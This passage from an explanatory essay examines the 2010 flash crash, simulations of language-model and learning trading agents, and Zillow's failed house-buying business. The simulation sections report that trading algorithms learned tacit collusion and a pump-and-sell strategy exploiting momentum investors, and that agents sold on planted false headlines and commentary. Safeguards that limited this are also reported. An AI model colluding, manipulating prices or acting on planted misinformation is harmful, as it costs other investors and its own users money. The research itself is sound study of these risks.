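Prices in different markets should then drift apart, and they did so seconds before the crash. *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash* (Menkveld, 2017) reports unusually wide gaps between the E-mini and SPY, and between the prices of individual shares on different exchanges. The 31 shares that crashed hardest show the same pattern. For example, the price of the manufacturer 3M's shares on one exchange, BATS, moved away from the price on the others just before the plunge. The shares whose prices separated first were also the first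 to crash, according to *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, an INSEAD Knowledge article by Yueshen.

When the gap was widest, the lowest offer for the E-mini was more than 1 per cent below the highest bid for SPY. A gap like this is good evidence that the link between the two had failed. The fund did much of its selling while the gap was open, and Yueshen estimates that this lost it between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or roughly 2 to 6 per cent of the value of the sale.

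This explains how a sale that the market might have absorbed on another day could do so much damage, but not what broke the link. There may have been a technical fault, or arbitrageurs may have withdrawn because prices were already moving too fast to trade both sides safely. In the second case, the gaps were an early symptom of the crash rather than its cause. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive".

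### The case against Navinder Sarao

Five years after the crash, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working in London, with *spoofing*, which means misleading other traders about supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. They alleged that he had contributed to the crash by repeatedly placing large sell orders slightly above the market price and withdrawing them before anyone could buy. In 2016 he pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing.

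*A looter, yes. But the cause of the Flash Crash...Noooo*, a commentary by the data company IHS Markit, compares his $170 million to $200 million of orders with the fund's $4.1 billion and likens him to a looter in a blackout. The size comparison is a little unfair to the prosecutors, because the fund released its orders gradually, whereas the spoof orders were visible to everyone at once. They amounted to more than 3,000 contracts, which would matter to a computer that uses the waiting orders to judge which way the price will go. A program that watched those orders instead of volume would have been a target for the same deception.

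We can't tell from the account records how much the spoofing mattered, because they contain only completed trades and Sarao never intended his spoof orders to trade. But prosecutors accused him of using the same method on many other days, and none of those days had a crash like this one. So at most he made a fragile market somewhat weaker. WatersTechnology's *(Still) Deconstructing the Flash Crash*, written while he was fighting extradition, concluded that there were still only theories about the cause.

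These explanations are compatible. A nervous market, a large, self-accelerating sale, failing arbitrage and false orders could all have been necessary. Nobody can rerun that afternoon with one of them removed, although researchers have since simulated crashes of this size with AI agents.

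## AI trading agents in simulated markets

By September 2026, the US brokerage Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 accounts for trading by AI agents, according to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026). Wang and Saxena name RockAlpha and Composer as other services whose agents already manage real money. These agents run on language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, which can read news and prices and write orders. The number of accounts doesn't show how much money the agents control or how often they trade.

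Professional traders also use machine learning heavily. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that trading based on machine learning makes up 60 to 70 per cent of share trading volume in the United States and other major markets. The estimate doesn't separate programs that use a model only to forecast prices from agents that work out their own strategies, so it doesn't show how common those agents are.

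According to *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026), researchers can't learn much about the effects of trading algorithms from market data, partly because outsiders don't know which traders use which algorithms. The limited evidence on market-wide effects therefore comes from simulation. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 185 studies published up to the end of September 2026. Only 80 tested a system that made trading decisions, and only 47 of those reported trading costs. Many researchers test an agent on past prices, which can't reveal its price impact because past prices don't react to its orders.

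### When errors don't average out

Hadfield and Koh argued that a market can absorb the mistakes of AI shoppers if those mistakes are independent. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) works out what happens when trading agents' mistakes are correlated.

Suppose that each of N agents makes an error with variance σ², a measure of how widely the errors spread. Write ρ for the average correlation between two agents' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always match. To find the variance of the average error, add the N variances to the N(N − 1) covariances between different agents, each equal to ρσ², and divide by N²:

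variance of average error = (Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²) / N²

= (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

The first term shrinks as more agents join the market, but the second stays the same, so the variance cannot fall below it. With N = 100, ρ = 0.5 and σ² = 1, the variance is 0.005 + 0.5 = 0.505. If the errors were independent, the variance would be 0.01.

| Number of agents | Variance when ρ = 0 | Variance when ρ = 0.1 | Variance when ρ = 0.5 |
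|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.109 | 0.505 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.101 | 0.501 |

When the correlation ρ between agents' errors is 0.5, a hundred agents average out their errors no better than two independent ones would. Even when ρ is 0.1, a hundred agents are equivalent to only about nine independent ones. Wang and Saxena cite a study in which ten language-model forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, which by the formula corresponds to a ρ of roughly 0.7.

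### Do more capable models err alike?

To measure ρ, Ross and colleagues gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios that differed in the gap between a share's price and its true value, the recent price trend, the volatility and analysts' views. For each model, they averaged five answers per scenario and removed the part of the trade that the price gap explained. They then compared what was left across all 21 pairs of models.

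The correlation was higher for pairs of models with better general ability scores, both on an exam of knowledge and reasoning and on a website where people vote on models' answers. The variance of a single model's leftover trades was 0.021, and the estimated floor was 0.010, so the average ρ was about 0.5, as in the worked example.

These leftover trades are not necessarily errors. All the models saw the same price trends and analysts' views, so sensible responses to them would also produce correlated leftover trades, as Ross and colleagues acknowledge. Averaging five answers also removes chance variation that would affect a live agent's orders, so agents that act on a single answer are probably less correlated than the study's figures suggest. If less capable models give more erratic answers, that could explain part of the link with capability. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs,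 so the pairs provide weaker evidence than 21 separate observations would.

Ross and colleagues also conclude that buying models from more companies doesn't address the main cause, because pairs from the same company were not significantly more correlated than other pairs. But the paper lists eight models, two each from Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and any seven of them include only three pairs from the same company, which is too few to rule out a substantial effect.

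### Prices with sound and false information

The next experiment put the models into a simulated market for one share. Its true value started at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the 100 rounds and dropped to 90 after two thirds. Some traders bought and sold at random. The rest were agents that all ran on the same language model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite). Every agent received a slightly inaccurate estimate of the true value. With all three models, the price stayed closer to the true value as agents replaced random traders.

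The price rule explains much of this result. The price changed each round by δ times the average order per trader. If the average agent orders λ shares for every dollar of mispricing and there are no random traders, then

new gap = (1 − δλ) × old gap.

Gemini had a λ of about 1.51 and Sonnet about 1.15. If δ is 0.1 (an invented value), a $20 gap between price and true value shrinks to about $3.90 after ten rounds with Gemini and $5.90 with Sonnet. In the simulation, Gemini's agents tracked the true value best and Sonnet's tracked it worst, even though Sonnet was the most capable of the three models. But larger orders help only if the market is deep enough. In the same equation, the price overshoots the true value when δλ is above 1, and the swings grow when δλ is above 2.

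Discovering a price is harder than following an estimate of the true value. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) tested price discovery by repeating a 1962 experiment by the economist Vernon Smith with language models in place of people. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers posted offers, and each knew only the price at which a trade would stop being profitable for them. Theory predicts six trades a round at $2.00. By the fifth round, the human traders' prices typically differed from $2.00 by 3.5 per cent. The figure was 11.7 per cent for GPT-5.4 mini, 15.6 per cent for the larger GPT-5.4 and 28.1 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two larger models also missed about 30 per cent of the possible gains from trade. GPT-5.4's agents often kept improving their offers by one cent without ever closing a deal.

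Ross and colleagues' agents did not face this difficulty, because they had an estimate of the true value and a simulated dealer was always ready to trade. Their study shows that language models can push a price towards a value they have been given, but it doesn't show that a market made up mostly of such agents would reach the true value by itself.

Ross and colleagues then added commentary to what the agents saw. In one version, the eight comments each round pointed in no consistent direction, and every order still pushed the price towards the true value. In the other, all eight comments claimed that the estimate of the true value was 25 to 30 per cent too high and told agents to trade on a lower figure. In this second version, the price moved further from the true value as the number of agents increased. When agents made up the whole market, the average error was five to seven times as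 large as with random traders alone. Only 68 per cent of Gemini's orders, 54 per cent of Haiku's and 42 per cent of Sonnet's pushed the price towards the true value.

The agents' errors were correlated because the researchers gave every agent the same false comments. The experiment therefore shows how much damage a shared mistake can do, but not how likely one is. The simulated market also had no investors who still trusted the original estimate. In a real market, such an investor could buy the underpriced share and push its price back up. The researchers tested one model at a time and, as they acknowledge, did not test how the effect changes with the number of agents. Their claim that better models can create riskier markets combines the correlations from the 64 scenarios with the damage in the simulated market. No experiment compared markets across enough models to test the claim directly.

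### A run on a simulated fund

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, study another way for investors to go wrong together. The European Central Bank published the paper in its working paper series, but the views are the authors' own. They built a game in which 50 investors each hold one share in a fund, and 30 of them must decide whether to redeem it for 1 now or stay. The fund has to sell assets at a loss to pay those who leave, so each redemption uses up 1.25 of its assets. Those who stay share what remains and earn a return that depends on the state of the economy, θ, which runs from 0 to 1. If W investors redeem,

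payoff from staying = 2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W).

When θ = 0.7, staying pays 1.4 if nobody else redeems, compared with 1 for redeeming. If the other 29 investors all redeem, staying pays only 0.92, so the last investor should redeem too. Redeeming is always the better choice when θ is below 0.5, and staying is always better when θ is above about 0.77. Between those values, a full run on the fund and no run at all are both stable outcomes.

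The first set of investors used *Q-learning*, a simple form of learning by trial and reward. Each agent keeps a score for each action in each state of the economy and updates it after every round:

new score = 0.9 × old score + 0.1 × payoff.

The agent usually picks the action with the higher score. It sometimes picks at random to gather experience, but does so less often as training continues. After 500,000 rounds, the 30 agents behaved almost identically, all redeeming when θ was below about 0.56 and all staying when it was higher. A rational investor would do the same if each of the others decided by tossing a coin.

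Anand and colleagues then added the risk of default. The fund paid its full return with probability θ and nothing otherwise. This does not change the average payoff from staying invested, so investors who care only about the average should behave as before. But the Q-learning agents redeemed far more often, even when staying was the better choice regardless of what others did.

For example, suppose θ is 0.8 and nobody else redeems. Staying pays 1.6 on average, so the agent's score for staying hovers around 1.6. A default pays nothing and cuts that score by a tenth. Five defaults in a row take it from 1.6 to 0.94, below the certain payoff of 1 from redeeming. The chance of five in a row is only about 1 in 3,000, but training is long enough for it to happen. From then on the agent redeems, and only a random choice to stay could correct the score. Those choices become rare. Each agent that redeems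 also reduces the payoff for those who stay, which lowers their scores for staying.

Anand and colleagues call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove once and then avoids cold ones too. The agents coordinate on an outcome that is bad for all of them.

The result depends on the settings. When a default paid 0.75 instead of nothing, with the average payoff unchanged, the level of θ at which agents stopped redeeming fell by about 0.2. A slower learning rate delayed the run. If the agents had kept experimenting at a constant rate, they could have recovered from bad luck. Anand and colleagues reject that option as unrealistic because experiments cost money. Their objection is fair, but a firm could instead train its agents on simulated defaults or give them the odds. The experiment shows that a common learning rule can produce a run for no good reason, but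 it doesn't show that trading firms use the rule in this form.

The second set of investors were 30 separate copies of the language model DeepSeek R1, all with the same instructions. Default risk barely affected them because they calculated the average payoff. They also behaved as theory predicts when the economy was clearly weak or clearly strong. In between, some redeemed and others stayed. In their written reasoning, some copies predicted that the others would stay, some predicted that they would redeem, and some treated both as equally likely. The researchers had turned off deliberate randomness, so tiny numerical differences between runs must have changed the model's decision.

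### Why the two studies of language models differ

Ross and colleagues found that language models behave alike, whereas Anand and colleagues found that copies of a single model behave differently from one another. Both findings can be right because the tasks were so different. In Ross and colleagues' task, the share had a true value, and the agents received an estimate of it. In the middle range of Anand and colleagues' fund game, the right choice depends on what the other investors will do, and the instructions didn't include that information.

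The studies also measured agreement differently. Ross and colleagues averaged each model's answers and asked whether different models changed their trades in similar ways from one scenario to the next. Anand and colleagues looked at how individual copies split in the same situation. A group can show agreement on the first measure but not the second, as in the fund game, where copies became more willing to stay as the economy improved but still disagreed within each situation. Averaging five answers would have hidden much of that disagreement.

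A further experiment by Anand and colleagues supports this explanation. Instead of showing the agents the state of the economy, they gave each one its own slightly inaccurate estimate. All 30 copies reasoned that the others would redeem if their estimates fell below some cut-off, and that they should do the same. In one simulation 14 stayed and 16 redeemed, but only because their estimates differed. The Q-learning agents, by contrast, redeemed more often than theory predicts when given inaccurate estimates, though without a full run.

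So it would be unwise to count on language models to make different decisions from one another in a crisis. In the fund game, a widely read comment that investors were leaving might have given every copy the same expectation and started a run. Nobody has tested this, but the false commentary in Ross and colleagues' market had much the same effect. There is also some doubt about the beliefs that Anand and colleagues report, because they come from the model's written reasoning, which may not fully reflect what led to its decision.

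### Four hundred agents in a falling market

Wang and Saxena simulated something closer to the flash crash of 2010. They first measured how three language models, which they call Luna, DeepSeek and Gemini, would manage a holding of 300 shares in various situations. When the price fell without news, Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89 per cent of cases when the price fell by 6 per cent and the holding had already lost money. Gemini sometimes bought and sometimes sold after a fall.

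The researchers then let hundreds of agents trade according to these measured tendencies in a market for one share worth $100. Each agent decided once every four minutes, about as long as one published research design takes to reach a decision. The market also contained value traders, who knew the share's worth and bought 80 shares a second for every dollar that the price was below it. When someone sells steadily, the price therefore falls until the value traders buy as fast as the seller sells:

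fall in dollars = shares sold per second / 80.

To imitate the 2010 flash crash, a large seller sold 220,000 shares in five minutes, or about 733 a second. The formula gives a fall of $9.17, and the price fell 9.2 per cent in the simulation without DeepSeek agents. It fell 17.3 per cent with 400 of these agents in the market and 23.7 per cent with 800. If we treat 9.2 per cent as the first effect in the feedback formula, the gain was about 0.47 with 400 agents and 0.61 with 800. These gains are rough estimates, because an agent that has sold all its shares can't sell again.

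With 400 Gemini agents, the fall was only 10.8 per cent, and Luna agents made no difference. The headline result therefore depends on one model's tendency to sell at a loss. Wang and Saxena measured this tendency from nine answers in each situation. When they resampled those answers, the fall was mostly between 15.8 and 18.1 per cent.

When shown an unconfirmed report that the company was under investigation, DeepSeek and Gemini sold in every case and Luna in 77 per cent, nearly always the whole holding. Without the agents, this false report moved the price in the simulated market by 0.1 per cent, but with 400 agents of any of the three models the price fell by about 9.6 per cent. When a single seller sold the 120,000 shares that the agents held together over ten minutes, the price fell by only 2.6 per cent. The agents sold within four minutes, so the market had less time to absorb the shares.

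Wang and Saxena tested four kinds of safeguard. The first was a version of the trading pause that US exchanges apply to shares in large companies. It kept the price within 5 per cent of its average over the previous five minutes, and stopped trading for five minutes if the price stayed at that limit for 15 seconds. The other three safeguards applied to the agents. A source check let an agent act on a headline only if a second source confirmed it. A loss limit capped each agent's holding at 300 shares and stopped the agent from trading once it had lost 3 per cent. An automatic freeze blocked the agents' new orders for ten minutes after any unusually sharp fall within a minute. The loss limit and the freeze worked outside the language model, so no answer from the model could override them.

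| 400 DeepSeek agents | Fall after the false headline | Fall after the large sale |
|---|---|---|
| No agents, for comparison | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| No safeguard | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 12.9% |
| Source check | 0.1% | 17.3% |
| Loss limit | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| Automatic freeze | 1.1% | 9.2% |

The exchange's trading pause never started in 300 runs with the false headline, because the agents' orders arrived over four minutes and the average that set the limit fell along with the price. After the large sale, the pause started about twice per run and prevented over half of the extra fall.

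The source check kept every agent from acting on the false headline, because no second source confirmed it. It made no difference after the large sale, when the agents were reacting to the price. The check also had to work for nearly all the agents. When it failed for half of the 400, the headline still caused a crash in 88 per cent of runs.

The loss limit worked because it stopped agents from trading instead of making them sell. When Wang and Saxena replaced it with a stop-loss, which sells an agent's holding after a 3 per cent loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. A stop-loss looks prudent for one investor, but when every agent used one, each sale pushed others past their own limits, much as portfolio insurers' sales in 1987 triggered further sales.

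A drawback of the freeze is that it also stops agents when there is no shock. In an hour without one, it stopped 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times.

Wang and Saxena also varied the market. When DeepSeek agents made decisions every minute instead of every four minutes, the price fell 35.9 per cent after the large sale, because the agents sold more before the value traders could respond. Doubling the number of value traders reduced the fall to 8.6 per cent with agents, compared with 4.6 per cent without agents. Agents were less dangerous when they made decisions at different intervals. When each had its own interval of between one and ten minutes, the false headline led to a crash of at least 5 per cent in 13 per cent of runs with 400 agents, but in 97 per cent of runs with 600. Crashes were just as frequent in a smaller test in which Luna made new decisions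 as the simulated price changed, instead of following its measured tendencies.

The biggest simplification is that every agent owns the same share. Wang and Saxena found that in a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents always caused a crash after the headline. They note that this is about 1 per cent of Robinhood's accounts for AI agents. But all 1,500 would have to hold that share and follow the same model. Real customers own many different shares, so the simulation probably overstates how closely agents' holdings match. The value traders are also unrealistic, because they never run out of money or become too afraid to buy. In 1987 and 2010, many of the traders who usually bought withdrew when they were most needed, so the simulation probably understates how fragile the rest of the market can be.

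### Coordination without communication

In the studies so far, agents lose money by acting alike, but agents can also learn to act alike because it is profitable. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found that trading algorithms can keep their profits above the competitive level without any agreement, communication or intent.

Suppose that two speculators both know that a share priced at $100 is really worth $110, and that every thousand shares they buy raises its price by $1. (These numbers are invented.) If one buys x thousand shares and the other buys y thousand, the first earns

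profit = x × (10 − x − y) thousand dollars.

| | Each buys | Price | Each earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing | 3,333 shares | $106.67 | $11,100 |
| Acting as a cartel | 2,500 shares | $105.00 | $12,500 |

Both speculators earn more if they hold back, but either could earn still more in a single round by cheating. If one buys 3,750 shares while the other keeps to 2,500, the cheater earns about $14,100, but the price rises to $106.25 instead of $105, which reveals the cheating. If the other speculator responds by competing for the next two rounds, the cheater gains about $1,600 once and loses about $1,400 twice, so cheating doesn't pay. The two don't need to communicate, because they can get all the information they need from the price.

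Dou and colleagues gave Q-learning algorithms private information about a share and let them trade in a simulated market that also contained a dealer, long-term investors and traders who bought and sold at random. When random trading moved the price very little, the algorithms learned to trade cautiously and to punish any that didn't. With somewhat more random trading, an unexpected price no longer revealed much about what the other algorithms had done, and the collusion broke down.

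It returned when random trading was heavy, but for a different reason. Large trades sometimes lost money by bad luck, and the algorithms stopped making them too soon. This is the hot stove effect again, but here the excess caution raises everyone's profit. Goldstein calls the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity".

Other investors lose in both cases. With fewer informed trades, the price reflects less of what the speculators know. In the invented example, it reflects half of the good news instead of two thirds. Goldstein reports that the market also becomes less liquid.

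Goldstein is fairly confident that these results apply to real markets, because an algorithm, unlike a person in a laboratory, doesn't behave differently because it is in an experiment. But the simulated market can still differ from a real one. Real algorithms come from firms that use different methods and data and often change their algorithms. A strategy that takes a long time to learn against the same few opponents may never develop if the opponents keep changing. Struski and colleagues' language-model agents often traded far from the competitive price simply because they bargained badly, so such prices alone are not good evidence of collusion.

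### Agents that plan ahead

The algorithms in that study react to past results but don't anticipate how their trades will change the market. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, a second working paper by the same three economists, studies algorithms that do. Its simulated market includes investors who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall, and traders with limited money to bet against mispriced shares.

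The planning algorithms learned to exploit investors who follow prices. Goldstein describes how, after good news, the algorithms bought heavily at the same time and pushed the price above the share's true value, which drew in the followers. The algorithms then sold to the followers and let the price fall back. The algorithms that only react did not do this. As before, the algorithms did not communicate with each other.

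This would be more serious than trading too cautiously, because it makes prices more volatile and can end in a crash. It would also undermine the common defence that speculators help prices reflect the facts, because these speculators know the share's true value and profit by moving the price away from it.

The strategy depends on followers who keep buying because the price has risen. Real investors who lost money this way might stop, and other traders might learn to sell early. Several algorithms must also switch from buying to selling at about the same time, which is probably harder when they come from different firms. If this happened in a real market, regulators would struggle to prove it because, as Goldstein points out, they traditionally look for evidence of communication or intent, and these algorithms can carry out the strategy without either.

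## Zillow's purchase of houses by forecast

The automated sellers of 1987 and 2010 could sell their holdings within minutes, if only at a bad price, but a company that buys houses has to wait months to sell them. Zillow, a US property website best known for the Zestimate, its automatic estimate of a home's value, began buying houses in 2018 through a service called Zillow Offers. When an owner requested and accepted an offer, Zillow bought the house, renovated it lightly and put it back on the market. Companies that do this are known as iBuyers. Zillow's forecasts came from models fitted to past data, whereas the automated sellers of 1987 and 2010 followed fixed rules.

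Rich Barton, Zillow's co-founder and chief executive, told investors that the company had aimed to act as a dealer, earning a little on each house, rather than bet on house prices. But Zillow held each house for months, so it couldn't avoid betting on prices. Its plan depended on forecasting them three to six months ahead, accurately enough to keep the result within 2 per cent of break-even. Fortune (2021) points out that the average American homeowner stays in a home for more than ten years, so a bad few months matter far less to an owner than they did to Zillow.

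The accounts that Zillow (2021) published for the third quarter of 2021 show how little room there was for error.

| Average for each house sold | Dollars |
|---|---|
| Sale price | 386,772 |
| Purchase price | 354,482 |
| Renovation | 7,369 |
| Upkeep, taxes and insurance | 2,412 |
| Selling costs | 13,326 |
| Interest | 2,102 |
| Left over | 7,081 |

Zillow held these houses for 74 days on average. If they had sold for 2 per cent less, Zillow would have made no profit on them, even before paying for advertising, software and most of its staff.

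### The third quarter of 2021

Zillow bought 9,680 houses in that quarter and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). Its inventory rose from about 3,100 houses to 9,790. On 2 November, Zillow announced that it would close the service and cut about a quarter of its workforce of more than 6,400. It also wrote down its unsold houses by about $304 million, because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get back.

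That comes to about $31,000 per house in stock. Some of this was renovation and selling costs, which Zillow would have paid anyway. If those costs matched the averages in the table, the expected resale price was only about $10,000 below the purchase price.

Zillow expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million, mostly on houses it had agreed to buy but did not yet own. Williams (2021) cites a Wall Street Journal figure of about 8,200 such houses, so the expected loss was again around $30,000 each. Zillow now knew the prices were too high but still planned to complete the purchases. The events unfolded more slowly than a flash crash, but managers had still committed the company to thousands more houses by the time they saw the error.

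### When price growth slowed

Barton explained that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated". Zillow's result on the houses it sold was 5.76 per cent above break-even in the second quarter, and it expected a result 5 to 7 per cent below break-even in the fourth. The second-quarter profit also reflected a forecasting failure, because prices had risen faster than the models predicted.

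The second figure looks like distribution shift. To illustrate with invented growth rates, suppose a model has learned from recent sales that prices rise by 1.5 per cent a month, so it predicts a rise of about 6 per cent over four months. If growth slows to 0.5 per cent a month, the house gains only about 2 per cent. On a $350,000 house the difference is $14,000, about twice the average profit in the table. Fortune reported in December 2021 that house-price growth had begun to slow.

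Independent errors about individual houses would have done much less harm. If they were typically 5 per cent, they would have averaged out to about 0.05 per cent over 9,790 houses. An error about the whole market doesn't average out. The AI trading agents' correlated errors didn't either, though in Zillow's case one company made all the mistakes.

Ali Wolf, an economist at the housing data company Zonda, says in Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program* that "COVID broke our models", but Barton declined to use the pandemic as an excuse. He said on Zillow's call with investors that day that it would be naive to assume that such disruptions would not happen again.

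Slower growth can't be the full explanation, however. A house bought at its current value doesn't resell for less just because prices are rising more slowly. Unless prices were falling in its markets, Zillow must have paid more for many houses than they were worth at the time. It may have paid in advance for growth that never came, or it may have ended up with the wrong houses.

### Which owners accept

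A company might make offers on three houses, each worth $300,000. Its forecasts are unbiased but imperfect, so it offers $280,000, $300,000 and $320,000. The first owner refuses, the second has no particular reason to sell, and the third accepts gladly. The company has bought one house and overpaid by $20,000, even though its average offer was right. Buying more houses doesn't help, because owners are still more likely to accept the offers that are too high.

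*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) analyses a closely related problem. People who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased, because the highest estimate is likely to be one that erred upwards. If three options have equal true value and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of $20,000, the highest estimate is on average about $17,000 too high. The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ widely, and this pattern held after Smith and Winkler corrected some of their simulated figures.

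Their remedy is to distrust surprising estimates by a calculated amount. Suppose that the values of similar houses typically differ from their average by $40,000 and that forecasts are typically wrong by $20,000. Then the company should count only

40² / (40² + 20²) = 0.8

of any gap between a forecast and the average. It would treat a house forecast at $50,000 above the average as $40,000 above.

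This helps when the company does the choosing, but in Zillow's business the owners also chose whether to sell, and they knew things about their houses that were not in the model's data. The company therefore also has to allow for the owner's decision to accept. Suppose it offers 4 per cent less than its forecast, and owners will accept up to 4 per cent less than the true value for a quick sale. It then buys only the houses it has overestimated. If errors follow a bell curve, the average overestimate on those houses is 0.8 times the typical error.

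| Typical forecast error | Average overestimate on houses bought | Price paid compared with true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 3.2% below |
| 2.5% | 2% | 2% below |
| 5% | 4% | about equal |
| 7.5% | 6% | 2% above |

With a typical forecast error of 5 per cent, selection cancels out the whole discount. If the company protected itself by offering 8 per cent less than its forecast, only about one owner in five would accept, and it would still pay only 1.2 per cent less than the houses are worth. Zillow in fact bought from only about 10 per cent of the serious sellers who asked for an offer, though many of the others may have expected to do better on the open market.

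Distribution shift and selection can also reinforce each other. When a market cools, owners may notice that houses on their street are taking longer to sell before those sales reach a model's data. An offer based on last month's growth then looks generous to nearly every owner, and more of them accept. The company may welcome the higher acceptance rate when it may be the first sign that the company is overpaying.

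### What the sales records show

The best evidence on selection covers the whole industry. *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2020) used records of house sales from 2013 to 2018 in Phoenix, Las Vegas, Dallas, Orlando and a suburban county near Atlanta, including more than 6,000 purchases and sales by iBuyers. It compared houses with the same recorded features in the same postcode and quarter. iBuyers paid 3.6 per cent less than other buyers, or about $9,000 on a typical house, and resold for 1.6 per cent more than other sellers received.

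A simple pricing model was fitted to house sales from 2006 to 2012, before iBuyers existed. Its errors showed which houses were hard to value, such as those on large plots. iBuyers bought none of the hardest quarter, even in places where they were active. Among the houses they did buy, they made their lowest returns on those that were harder to value. Adverse selection would produce this pattern, but unusual houses may also be slower to resell.

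Buchak and colleagues then built a model of the housing market. When they took away the iBuyers' ability to tell good houses from bad ones with the same recorded features, the iBuyers' share of sales fell from about 5 per cent to just over 1 per cent. More careful valuation doesn't solve the problem if it takes time, because owners are paying for speed. In the model, a buyer with perfect information but no speed did almost no business. Tomasz Piskorski, a co-author, says in an article for Columbia Business School that a valuation error of just above 5 per cent is enough to make the iBuyers' share collapse. The example in the table above fails at about the same point, though this is partly luck because its discounts are invented.

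In the model, owners of good houses in a very hot market have little reason to accept a lower price from an iBuyer, because their houses sell quickly anyway. iBuyers therefore buy few houses, and mostly poor ones. This result is directly relevant to 2021, but the data end in 2018, just as Zillow was starting, so they can't show whether this happened to Zillow.

### Published estimates and sale prices

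Zillow also publishes its estimates for buyers and sellers. If a high estimate persuades a seller to ask for more and a buyer to pay more, the sale will partly confirm the estimate, which makes the estimate a performative prediction. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) cites a 2020 paper by Malik as evidence that Zillow's estimates directly affect sale prices.

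The effect of published estimates on sale prices is hard to measure because features such as a new kitchen raise both the estimate and the price, whether or not anyone reads the estimate. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that if the estimate is a fixed function of the house's features, data on estimates and prices are not in general enough to separate the estimate's effect from that of the features. The two can be separated under certain conditions, for instance if the estimates contain some randomness or come in steps. If a website rounded its estimates to the nearest $10,000, two nearly identical houses valued at $304,900 and $305,100 would appear as $300,000 and $310,000, and a gap between their sale prices would probably be due to the displayed estimates. Researchers can separate the effects only if someone has recorded the estimates that people saw.

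How long an error lasts depends on the feedback gain, which is the amount each extra dollar of estimate adds to the sale price. If the gain is 30 cents and the model uses the sale price as its next estimate, an error of $10,000 shrinks to $270 in three rounds.

iBuyers' purchases can affect prices too. Buchak and colleagues found that after iBuyers entered a market, prices rose and houses sold faster, even in sales that did not involve them. A model trained on those sales would be learning partly from its owner's own buying.

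A Zillow spokesperson told CNN Business that the company used the Zestimate only as "a starting point" for its offers. An inflated estimate could still have raised both the offers and the sale prices that the models learned from. This feedback was probably a minor factor at most, because weak feedback can't easily explain a swing in results from almost 6 per cent above break-even to at least 5 per cent below it in two quarters.

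### Were the growth targets to blame?

Some of the evidence suggests that Zillow's managers, rather than its models, were responsible for the losses. Barton had always said that Zillow Offers would make consistent profits only at a large scale, so there was pressure to buy. According to *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (Krechevsky, 2021), Zillow bought 3,800 houses in the second quarter and two and a half times as many in the third. The houses it sold in the third quarter, most of which it had bought earlier, still made money on average. The losses were on houses bought during the rush. This comparison makes the earlier purchases look a little better than they were, because the houses that sell first are often the ones a company has bought well.

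Zillow's target may have led it to raise its offers at the worst moment. A result of 5.76 per cent above break-even was far outside the 2 per cent limit, and the obvious way to get back inside it was to pay owners more. Higher offers would also have helped Zillow buy many houses in a market where, according to Buchak and colleagues' model, owners of good houses should have been turning iBuyers down. This is a guess, because Barton did not say that the company raised its offers for either reason.

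Zillow also bought houses faster than it could renovate and resell them. In October, two weeks before the closure, it stopped buying and blamed a backlog, Builder reported. Allen Parker, the finance chief, admitted that Zillow had "overestimated our ability to quickly scale operations", although he was explaining a shortfall in revenue, not the losses on houses. Delays also made forecasting harder, because the longer a house waited for a builder, the further ahead Zillow had to forecast its price.

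If Zillow's stock had stayed at about 3,100 houses, the same loss per house would have totalled less than $100 million instead of $304 million. So the growth targets explain most of the write-down's size. They explain the loss on each house only if Zillow grew by bidding more, and a company that did so would have an obvious reason to blame unpredictable house prices instead. Barton was still right that a company that can't forecast prices to within a few per cent shouldn't borrow billions of dollars to hold houses.

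### Opendoor

Bad management alone probably doesn't explain Zillow's losses, because Opendoor used the same method and also lost money. Opendoor was the largest iBuyer in Buchak and colleagues' data. It also made quick offers based on automated valuations, and it carried on after Zillow left. Piskorski, in an article from 2025 or later, describes its profit margins as persistently negative, generally between −5 and −15 per cent of revenue. Redfin, another property website, closed its own house-buying service in 2022.

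Opendoor's survival therefore shows that a bad forecast need not put an iBuyer out of business, but not that Opendoor had solved the forecasting problem. Zillow could also give up more easily than Opendoor, whose main business was buying and selling houses. Zillow's website and advertising business made $130 million before tax in the same quarter that Zillow lost $422 million on houses.

Company-wide margins are a crude measure. Zillow's were in the same range as Opendoor's, even though Zillow also had a profitable business besides buying houses. A better test would compare what the two companies paid for similar houses in the same towns in the summer of 2021, using public sales records like those Buchak and colleagues used. If Opendoor paid clearly less, Zillow's offers were the problem. If both paid about the same, the method is more likely to be at fault.

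## Automated forecasting and ordering in supply chains

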